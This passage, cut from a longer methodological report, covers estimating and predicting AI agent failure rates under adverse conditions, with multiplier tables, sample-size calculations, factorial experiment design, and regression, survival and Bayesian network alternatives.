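| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Some buttons need a double click, no notice | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

For every model, clutter did the least harm and the two double-click conditions did the most, always in the same order. The order of the other three conditions varied by model.

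The sizes carried over fairly well too. An analyst who predicted each model's results from its normal failure rate and the median multipliers of the other seven models would be off by about 2.5 percentage points on average over the 48 predictions, compared with 13.5 for an analyst who ignored the conditions. The largest error is nearly 10 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on double clicks with a notice. The notice raised Opus's score by 10.1 points but raised GLM-4.6V's by only 0.3.

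However, this was an easy test for the table because all eight models missed between 39% and 57% of checkpoints under normal conditions and shared the same websites, harness and 100-step limit. Without the notice, the models averaged 82 to 98 steps, so a different limit might have given a different multiplier.

The results from *AgentPerturb* are less encouraging. On APEX-Agents, altered inputs multiplied the odds of failure by anything from 1.0 to 8.3, depending on the model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash differ by one point on an index of general ability, but their multipliers were 1.3 and 8.3. Xu and colleagues also tested two pairs of older and newer models:

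| Older and newer model | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 | 2.5 and 2.3 | 1.4 and 2.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 and Kimi-K3 | 1.5 and 1.0 | 1.6 and 1.6 |

The newer GLM model appears slightly less sensitive to altered inputs on APEX-Agents and more sensitive on Toolathlon. But GLM-5.2 succeeded on only four of the 25 clean Toolathlon tasks, so one more success there would have raised its multiplier from 2.5 to 3.3, and one fewer would have lowered it to 1.8. The APEX-Agents odds are also only approximate, because that benchmark awards partial credit.

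More capable models are not reliably less sensitive either. In *AgentPerturb*, they tended to lose less performance, but the trend was too weak to be statistically significant with ten models. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 620 scientific problems with 13 kinds of disturbance and found that models with higher accuracy without disturbances could lose more.

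The ranking of conditions by harm seems to carry over from one agent to another better than the size of each effect, at least within one kind of work. In the Princeton study, for example, rewording was the most harmful condition for 13 of the 15 agents. But the most damaging alteration in *AgentPerturb* differed between its two benchmarks, so a company should not rely on a ranking from someone else's tasks.

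### How many runs a multiplier needs

To compare two failure rates p₁ and p₂, a researcher needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent runs in each group. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Failure rate to detect | Runs per group | Expected failures in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | about 200 | 20 and 39 |
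| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

A researcher needs to see about the same number of failures at each failure rate, so lower rates require more runs. At the lowest rate, one group would need more than twice the 10,140 runs per model in *One Success Isn't Reliability*.

Detecting that a condition raises an agent's failure rate is also easier than measuring by how much. If an agent fails 10% of 200 runs normally and 20% of 200 under some condition, the estimated multiplier is 2, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.3. Halving the interval's width on a logarithmic scale takes four times as many runs.

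### Why repeated runs count for less

Running the same task many times shows how reliable the agent is on that task but provides much less evidence about other tasks. If an agent fails a task 20 times because it misreads one clause of a policy, the researcher has found only one problem.

If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, then k runs on each of m tasks carry about as much information about the average failure rate as

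mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

runs on separate tasks. With 50 tasks, 20 runs of each and a ρ of 0.5, 1,000 runs are worth about 95. More repeats could never raise that above 100. In METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, about two-thirds of tasks had the same outcome on all six runs. That implies a ρ of roughly two-thirds, so six runs of one task were worth about 1.4 runs of separate tasks.

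Using the same tasks under both conditions helps because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. Jadhav and colleagues did this with McNemar's test, which counts only the problems whose outcome changed. In one comparison for GPT-4o-mini, 22 problems went from success to failure and six went from failure to success. The reported p-value of 0.004 overstates the evidence, because they chose the best prompt with one addition and the worst with three after seeing the results. With 27 prompts to choose from, the extremes would differ somewhat by chance alone.

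### An experiment on combined conditions

A factorial experiment could show which rule best predicts the combined effect of several conditions. Suppose a researcher chooses five conditions that a harness can switch on and off: irrelevant text in the context, a tight token cap, a missing detail in the request, occasional tool errors and a false rule in the policy. These give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The agent attempts every task once under each combination, with the same model, harness and grader throughout.

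The researcher calculates the multipliers from the cell with no adverse conditions and the five cells with one condition each, then uses each combination rule to predict the failure rates in the other 26 cells and compares the predictions with the observed rates. The conditions should be mild, because if the agent nearly always fails with two of them present, the researcher can't use the cells with three or more to tell which rule is more accurate.

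Every run helps to estimate all five effects, so the number of runs needed is manageable. If about 30% of runs fail, roughly 3,600 independent runs, or about 113 tasks in each of the 32 cells, would give an 80% chance of detecting a pair of conditions whose combined odds of failure are 1.5 times what multiplying their separate effects would predict. Repeating the experiment on several models would show whether interactions carry over from one model to another. Jadhav and colleagues' results suggest that they may not, since the two GPT-4.1 models did slightly better than predicted where the GPT-4o models did worse.

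A half fraction needs only 16 of the cells, such as those with zero, two or four adverse conditions. It can still separate the five single effects and ten paired effects if interactions among three or more conditions are negligible. Without that assumption, no paired effect can be separated from the joint effect of the other three conditions. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) has this limitation in its tests of combinations of five on/off changes to the training of small language models. All five together gave the best result. Dropping one change that had almost no average effect might have been better, but the study did not test that set of four.

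The full design is the better choice for agents. Once the harness can switch conditions on and off, adding cells takes little work, and 3,600 runs spread over 32 cells estimate the paired effects about as precisely as the same number spread over 16. This half fraction also has no cells with a single condition, so it can't measure the separate multipliers directly. Interactions among three conditions may also be negligible on one scale but not on another.

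### Alternatives to a table

Logistic regression is the closest alternative. Besides a multiplier for each condition, it can include effects for tasks and models:

log(odds of failure) = task effect + model effect + sum of condition effects

The task effect keeps a mix of easy and hard tasks from hiding a multiplicative pattern within each task. A researcher can add interaction terms and let each condition's effect vary by model. In a hierarchical version, the estimate for a model with little data moves towards the average for the other models, so one odd result on 25 tasks would have less influence. The regression also gives a range for an untested model, which will be wide if the tested models differ as much as those in *AgentPerturb*.

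Survival models also account for when an agent fails. In the most common kind, each condition multiplies the hazard, which is the risk of failing at each step if the agent hasn't failed already, and conditions can change during a run. Suppose the hazard is 1% per step and a long context doubles it from step 51 onwards. The agent then completes 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.98⁵⁰, or 22%, of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if the hazard never rises and 13% if it is doubled throughout. A table with one multiplier for a long context gives the same prediction whether the hazard doubles halfway through or is doubled from the start.

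Fitting these models requires the time at which each run went wrong, which may be hard to establish. Lyu and colleagues found that a disturbance can have no visible effect for several turns and then spoil the later steps that depend on it. The model can treat runs that reach a step limit as successful up to that point, but this underestimates the hazard if agents in trouble are the ones that use up their steps.

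Bayesian networks suit cases where one condition causes another. A network for agents might have arrows from task length to context length, from context length to lost information, and from lost information to failure. The analyst can then ask what would happen if the harness kept the context short on a long task, without counting the effect of context twice.

Groth's network of human factors shows how much data this takes. One of its nine factors, the load on the operator, depends on five others. With two levels of each, it needs a table of 32 columns. Groth's equations could not fill that table because they handled at most three causes. Groth used the factor's overall frequency instead, so the five causes had no effect on load in the network.

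The data also came only from errors, 158 of them. In the finished network, a poor attitude is present in 47% of cases where the operator's knowledge was poor, and in 87% where knowledge was adequate. This is probably because every case was an error, so when knowledge was adequate, something else usually had to be wrong. A company that studied only its agents' failed runs could mistake a similar pattern for cause and effect, but it can avoid this by keeping the successful runs too.

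HIP-LLM, from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, adds the mix of work. Software engineers call the mix of uses expected in deployment an operational profile. If w is each type of task's share of the work and s is the model's probability of success on it, the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure is

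R(n) = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …)ⁿ

The method groups related task types, such as two kinds of programming, so that results on one inform the estimate for the other. It also accepts a range of prior beliefs instead of a single one and gives a range of answers.

The profile, or mix of tasks, can matter as much as an adverse condition. GPT-4o correctly answered 91% of one set of reading questions and 55% of a harder set. If the harder set grew from 10% to 90% of the work, the failure rate would rise from 13% to 41%, and the chance of ten successes in a row would fall from 26% to 0.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84% on the two sets, the failure rate would rise only from 11% to 15%. The 55% may be a mistake, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues elsewhere describe GPT-4o as second best of the four models on the harder set.

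The HIP-LLM paper's comparison with simpler methods is not convincing evidence that HIP-LLM is more accurate. In two of the three large-sample tests, HIP-LLM's median estimate is below its 90% interval, which is impossible. The method also assumes that tasks are independent and that each starts in a fresh session. The paper says agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools need a different model. HIP-LLM has no terms for operating conditions, but an analyst could treat "refund with a vague request" and "refund with a clear request" as separate types of task.

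### What the prediction is for

A rough table is good enough for ranking what to fix, as long as the company also knows how often each condition occurs. Suppose an agent fails 5% of ordinary requests, 30% of vague ones and 40% of those where a tool breaks. Broken tools have the larger multiplier, 8 versus 6. But if 25% of requests are vague and tools break in 5% of cases, vague requests add 6.25 percentage points to the overall failure rate and broken tools add 1.75. If the two are equally easy to fix, the company should work on vague requests first. This would be true even if either multiplier were off by a large amount.

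Setting limits on where an agent may run is more demanding. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends minimum standards before an agent leaves a trial, with stricter ones for agents that act without review. An agent that fails 10% of the time may be useful to a programmer who checks its work, but unacceptable if it issues refunds alone. A table could help the company choose which conditions to test, but a predicted failure rate of 15% doesn't show that an agent is below a 20% limit when predictions can be off by 10 points, as in *StressWeb*. The company should run the agent under the conditions it plans to allow. About 300 independent runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate under those conditions is below 1%.

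A rough table of multipliers can't give a failure probability precise enough for a safety argument. If three multipliers are each uncertain by a factor of 2, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 3.3 when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 8 when they are all in the same direction. Direct testing avoids this problem, but showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 independent runs without a failure, drawn from the expected mix of work. Anyone making a safety argument also has to separate harmful failures from harmless ones. An agent that often stops to ask for help may be safe despite being unreliable, and an agent that rarely fails may still be unsafe if those failures delete a customer's records.
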